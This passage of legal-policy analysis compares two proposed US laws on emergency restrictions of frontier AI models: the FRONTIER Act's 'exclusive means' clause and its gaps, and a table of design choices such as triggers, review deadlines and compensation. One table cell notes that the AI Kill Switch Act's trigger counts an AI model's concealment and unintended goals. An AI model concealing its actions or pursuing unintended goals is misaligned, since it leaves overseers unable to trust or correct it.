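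FRONTIER's "exclusive means" clause is meant to stop the government from using some other law to avoid the new limits. No official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except under this bill. A developer could sue over any attempt to bypass it, and a president who claimed a constitutional power to act anyway would be in the weakest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power.

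The argument against such a clause is that nobody can foresee every emergency, and another law might fit the next one better. Congress could then amend the law, but perhaps not quickly enough.

The clause also has gaps. It covers only restrictions based largely on imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could avoid it by citing espionage or a chip shortage. It covers only measures that limit a model, so the Pentagon could still use the Defense Production Act to demand priority access. A stronger version would also prohibit the government from using an emergency order, or the threat of one, to obtain model weights, change contract terms or alter a model's responses about politics.

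The table applies these design choices to the two July bills.

| Design choice | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|
| Objective trigger | Partly: counts deaths and damage, but also includes concealment and unintended goals | Numerical threshold, applied to a forecast |
| Second decision-maker | Consultation only | Consultation only |
| Least restrictive measure | Order must be proportionate | Secretary must lift any part no longer needed |
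| Short clock | No expiry date | 45 days, then 90 days with unlimited renewals |
| Publication | Company tells users; report to Congress has no deadline | Final orders public, with redactions; Congress gets every order within 3 days |
| Fast review | Secretary answers within 5 days or the request fails; no deadline for the court | Hearing decision within 30 days; no ordinary court review during the provisional stage |
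| Compensation | None | None |
| Return of assets and deletion of weights | No seizure; no rule on government copies | No seizure; no rule on government copies |
| Bar on other ends | None | Other laws can't replace this one for imminent catastrophic risks; no rule against using orders as leverage |
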